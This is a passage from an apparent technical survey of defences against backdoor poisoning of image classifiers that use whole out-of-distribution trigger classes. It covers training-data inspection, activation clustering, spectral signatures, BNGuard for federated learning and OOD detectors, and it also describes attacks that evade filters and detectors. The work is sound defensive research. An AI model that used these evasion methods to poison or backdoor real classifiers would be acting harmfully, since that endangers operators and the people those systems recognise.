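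The authority could reduce the problem by also training a few models carelessly, for example with half the number of passes, and checking where their scores fall. It could also inspect the inverted images. If the images for one class consistently show something foreign to the dataset, and those from the clean models don't, a backdoor is a much better explanation than careless training. The published experiments include neither check.

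No theorem establishes a minimum amount by which a backdoor must change a model, so the evidence for the method is only experimental. Berta and colleagues tried trigger classes from CIFAR-100, ImageNet and VGGFace2, but a supplier can choose from unlimited others, including some that barely change the logits of normal images. They acknowledge that someone may find a better way to disguise a backdoor than the one they tested.

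## Screening training data, client updates and incoming images

Someone who trains or runs a model can screen for trigger images at stages that the buyer of a finished model has no access to. They can inspect the training images before training begins. In federated learning, they never receive those images, but they can examine the updates that participants send. During use, they can check each image before the classifier labels it. Most published tests of such screening used patterns added to ordinary images, so there is little direct evidence of how well it works against triggers that are an entire class of images.

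### Looking through the training images

The simplest check is for a person to look through the images in each class. How many they need to look at depends on how many trigger images the attacker added. In the CIFAR-10 example of Berta and colleagues, a third of the "horse" images showed fruit, so a random sample of 20 would miss the fruit about once in 3,300 tries. Harikumar and colleagues needed only 25 road signs in a class of 5,000. A random sample of 20 would miss all of them 90% of the time, and a reviewer would have to look at about 570 images for a 95% chance of seeing one. A grid of thumbnails makes this feasible, because a road sign among animals is easy to spot even at a small size.

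Faces are harder to tell apart by eye, so a defender could use a trusted face-recognition network to compute an embedding for every photograph in Anna's folder, then check whether the embeddings form two groups. Judging from how such networks normally perform, this should work well unless the stranger looks like Anna.

*From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that inspects face images automatically. Five vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text together, vote on whether an image contains a trigger, and the system then adds corrective noise to the flagged images. Wahida and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they describe triggers such as make-up, hats and glasses, and a stranger's ordinary portrait need not contain anything of that kind.

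### Two groups under one label

Other methods examine the trained network's internal activations. If a folder labelled "horse" contains horses and pears, the network may use different features to give them the same label, and its activations for the two may differ.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues introduced activation clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They are not the group behind the single-photograph face attack. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, runs every training image through it and records the last hidden layer's activations. For each label, the defender reduces these to ten numbers per image and uses *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the images into two groups.

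The method correctly sorted 99.97% of images into poisoned and clean in a handwritten-digit dataset where 10% of each class carried a pixel pattern. Clustering the raw pixels sorted 58.6% correctly. The method also sorted a traffic-sign dataset without error.

The algorithm always produces two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a further check to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues propose three. The defender can compare the sizes of the groups, since clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30. The silhouette score measures how clearly the groups separate. The most reliable check is to retrain the network without the suspect group and see how it labels those images. The score for this check is

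$$\text{ExRe} = \frac{\text{images that receive their original label}}{\text{images that receive the most common other label}}$$

and a value below 1 indicates poison. The first column of results below is measured. The other two are what one would expect for earlier examples if the clustering separated the images perfectly.

| Check | Pattern on 15% of a class (measured) | 2,500 fruit pictures among 5,000 horses (expected) | 290 photographs of a stranger among 320 of Anna (expected) |
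|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size | 15/85, suspicious | 33/67, looks clean | 48/52, looks clean |
| Silhouette score | Mostly 0.13 or more; clean classes at most 0.11 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Retraining | Most images return to the class they came from, suspicious | Few labelled "horse", suspicious | Few labelled "Anna", suspicious |

The size check fails here because the attacker added so many images. Retraining should do better, even though none of the ten classes is correct for fruit. If the retrained network labels a tenth of the fruit images "horse", the chance rate with ten classes, at least one other class must receive a tenth or more, so the score can't be above 1.

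All this depends on clustering separating trigger images from normal ones. It would in the two-feature example, where normal members of class A lie at (2, 0) and trigger images at (0, 3). But Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest a reason for their success that doesn't apply to an OOD class. A stop sign with a sticker still resembles the many correctly labelled stop signs in the training set, so the network has to distinguish stop signs from speed-limit signs. Every pear, however, is labelled "horse", so nothing in training requires the network to distinguish pears from horses.

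In one of their own tests, when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class, the network represented the three much less distinctly than digits with separate labels. Pears differ more from horses than a 7 does from a 9, so they might still form a clear group, but images of a stranger's face might not. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean images separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. A stranger who looks like Anna could be a similarly subtle trigger.

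Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for outliers instead of two groups. For each label, they take the activations *r*ᵢ of all images, subtract their average, and find the direction *v* in which the activations vary most. Each image gets the score

$$\tau_i = \big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains. If poisoned images make up a share ε of the class, the method provably works when their average activation μ<sub>*W*</sub> is far enough from the clean average μ<sub>*D*</sub>:

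$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. With 5% poison, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. With a third, as in the fruit example, 4.2σ is enough, although the guarantee also permits more errors as ε grows.

The method worked very well on CIFAR-10 images marked with a small coloured pixel or shape. In the main examples with 500 marked images added to a class of 5,000, it missed at most seven, and after retraining the attack succeeded about as rarely as on a clean network. It also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class.

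But removal becomes impractical when the trigger class is large. The defender doesn't know which class is poisoned, so the method removes 1.5 times the largest plausible number of poisoned images from every class. To allow for 2,500 fruit pictures, it would delete 3,750 of the 5,000 images in each clean class. To allow for 290 photographs of a stranger, it would delete 435 per person, more than some enrolled people have. A defender could still inspect the highest-scoring images by eye.

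A search found no tests of either method on a whole OOD trigger class. The closest is in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020), which puts wrong labels on unmodified images of a group within the normal data. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the attack lowered accuracy on one group of similar faces by 22 percentage points.

| Defence | Poison found | Training data removed | Loss of accuracy on the group afterwards |
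|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22 points |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 19 points |
| Spectral signatures | 45% | 15% | 29 points |

Activation clustering found all the poisoned samples but hardly helped, probably because it also discarded a quarter of the data, including correctly labelled faces needed for training. The groups contained only about 40 faces on average, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

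Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on automatic defences. If a learner labels each group of similar inputs using only that group's data, an attacker can corrupt at least one group with no more images than an average group contains. The proof does not cover defences that involve people, and the researchers conclude that careful analysis of the data may be irreplaceable. An OOD class should be even easier to corrupt, because it contains no correctly labelled images to outweigh the attacker's.

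### Updates from clients whose data nobody can inspect

Federated learning rules out this kind of inspection, because the participants, called clients, keep their images to themselves. In each round, the server sends the current weights θ<sup>*t*</sup> to *n* clients and adds the average of the changes they return, Δᵢ, to the shared model:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i^t$$

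The server can compare the clients' updates, and an update from a client that trained on unrelated images should look unusual. Xu and colleagues tested this with 20 clients that trained CIFAR classifiers. Four of the clients were malicious. They used handwritten digits from MNIST as the trigger class and gave them all one target label.

Existing filters mostly stopped the simple version of the attack on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum, which selects updates that lie close to the others, accepted 5.5% of the malicious updates, and FLAME, which compares the updates' directions, accepted 4.5%. They also rejected 39% and 29% of the honest updates, respectively. The filters failed against SoDa, a version of the attack that keeps malicious updates close to honest ones. Its attack success rate (ASR) was above 99% under seven of the eight existing defences on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

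Xu and colleagues designed a defence against this, BNGuard, which uses a side effect of batch normalisation. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values in each channel of the network by their mean and variance over the current batch of images. During training, each layer also keeps running averages of these means and variances for later use. The averages depend on the images, so they reveal something about data that the server can't inspect. In every round, the server does the following:

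1. It adds each client's update to the shared model to reconstruct that client's model.
2. It reads the running means and variances, one of each per channel, from the first batch-normalisation layer.
3. It reduces them to four numbers per client: the average and the variance of the means across channels, and the average and the variance of the variances.
4. It divides the clients into two clusters with *k*-means.
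5. It averages only the updates from the larger cluster.

The first layer works best because it is closest to the pixels. Digits on a plain background produce different edges and contrasts from photographs of animals, and later layers can obscure this difference. Xu and colleagues compared the layers on three test settings:

| Layers used | Honest updates accepted | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|
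| First | 99.2% | 1.5% |
| Middle | 66.9% | 51.6% |
| Last | 73.5% | 54.9% |
| All | 72.7% | 53.3% |

The paper calls the last column the "false positive rate". The paper treats an update accepted as benign as a positive, so a false positive is a malicious update that was accepted. In most work on detection, a false positive is the opposite error, an honest item that the detector flags.

Clients often have different kinds of data, for instance mostly cats for one and mostly trucks for another, which makes malicious updates harder to tell from benign ones. Across three degrees of unevenness, BNGuard kept the average ASR at 7.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.04% on CIFAR-100, whereas under FLAME it was above 99% on both. BNGuard had little room to improve in the standard CIFAR-10 setting, where even a perfect filter that removed every malicious update left an ASR of 5.9%, because a clean classifier also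 has to give the digits some label.

BNGuard requires batch normalisation, which vision transformers normally lack, and access to individual updates. It also requires an honest majority in every round, not just overall. If 45 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 20 at random, malicious clients form a majority in more than a fifth of rounds, and BNGuard would keep the wrong cluster. Even in a round without attackers, it discards the smaller cluster, and so may exclude honest clients with unusual data.

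None of the tests used a trigger that looks like the normal data. Besides digits, Xu and colleagues tried greyscale pictures of clothing and colour photographs of house numbers, and BNGuard accepted at most 3.5% of the malicious updates in those tests. But even house numbers have quite different edges and colours from animals or traffic signs. If the main task were face recognition and the trigger were a stranger photographed in the same way as everyone else, the first layer's statistics would probably hardly change, and BNGuard could miss the attack completely. Nobody has reported a test on faces, and Xu and colleagues don't report a test against an attacker who knows how BNGuard works.

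### Rejecting the picture at the door

The operator of a closed-set classifier can add an OOD detector, which rejects images unlike the kind of data the system was built for. This seems better suited to an out-of-distribution trigger such as a pear than STRIP and SCALE-UP, discussed earlier, which test for the behaviour of a patch.

The usual baseline accepts an image only if the classifier's highest softmax probability is above a threshold, because classifiers tend to be more certain about familiar images. Poisoning undermines this check. In the two-feature example, it raised the trigger image's probability from 0.50 to 0.998, above the 0.982 of a normal member of class A. Any threshold that rejects the trigger image therefore also rejects the normal one.

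The numbers in that example are invented, but real networks probably behave similarly, since training increases their confidence in the false label. In the single-photograph attack on a face classifier, the measured confidence was almost 1.0. The published ASRs for whole trigger classes are calculated only from predicted labels, so they don't show how many trigger images a confidence threshold would have stopped. The damage may also extend beyond the trigger class, because a classifier often assigns other OOD images to the poisoned class too.

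A detector could instead measure how far an image's activations are from those of normal images. If the activations come from the poisoned network, this method has the same uncertainty as activation clustering, because the network may have learned to represent pears much like horses. A detector fitted to the poisoned training set will count pears as normal horses, so the operator should fit it to images that somebody has checked.

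*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) presents AROS, an OOD detector, and reports strong results at separating images with backdoor triggers from clean ones. It notes that standard OOD images differ from the normal data in content, for example by showing house numbers instead of animals. A pear used as a trigger also differs in content, so it should be easier to detect than a trigger patch on a horse image, provided the detector's own features are trustworthy.

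Attackers can also target the detector. Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024), in *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, train a classifier so that one set of triggers (small perturbations) makes unfamiliar images seem familiar, and another makes familiar images seem unfamiliar. They measure detection by AUC, here the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence score than a random unfamiliar one. On PubFig, a collection of faces of public figures, the AUC was 97.9% without the triggers and 2.7% with them, so the triggers almost completely reversed the ranking. None of seven existing backdoor defences raised the AUC with triggers above 14.5%.

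These triggers are changes to an image, so the result doesn't show how a whole trigger class would affect a detector. It does show that a detector built on an untrusted classifier can be unsafe even if it performs well on ordinary test images. Taghavi and Mirzaei assume the attacker has access to only 10% of the clean training data.

An independent detector avoids much of this risk. The operator would train it on checked images, with a separate network that doesn't start from the supplier's weights. If errors in the two systems are independent, the share of trigger images that get through with the target label is

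$$\text{ASR}_{\text{system}} = \text{ASR} \times P(\text{detector accepts a trigger image})$$

If the ASR is 90% and the detector accepts 5% of pear images, the attack would succeed on 4.5% of them. The detector also rejects some normal images. If it rejects 5%, a system that processes 10,000 normal images a day would turn away 500.

These rates are invented, but older work may include measured rates for a whole trigger class. Jagielski and colleagues mention an attack from *Neural Trojans* (2017) that controls how a digit classifier labels other digits. According to Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, *Neural Trojans* also proposed filtering inputs before classification, with a trusted set of 10,000 to 60,000 images.

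A general OOD detector is of little use for faces, because a stranger's portrait is a normal face photograph. The operator needs an open-set check instead. If the classifier identifies a visitor as Anna, an independent face network could compare the visitor's image with her enrolment photograph. Few random strangers would pass, though an attacker could choose someone who resembles her. But a network that can make this comparison reliably can also recognise the staff by itself, so the operator would hardly need the suspect classifier.
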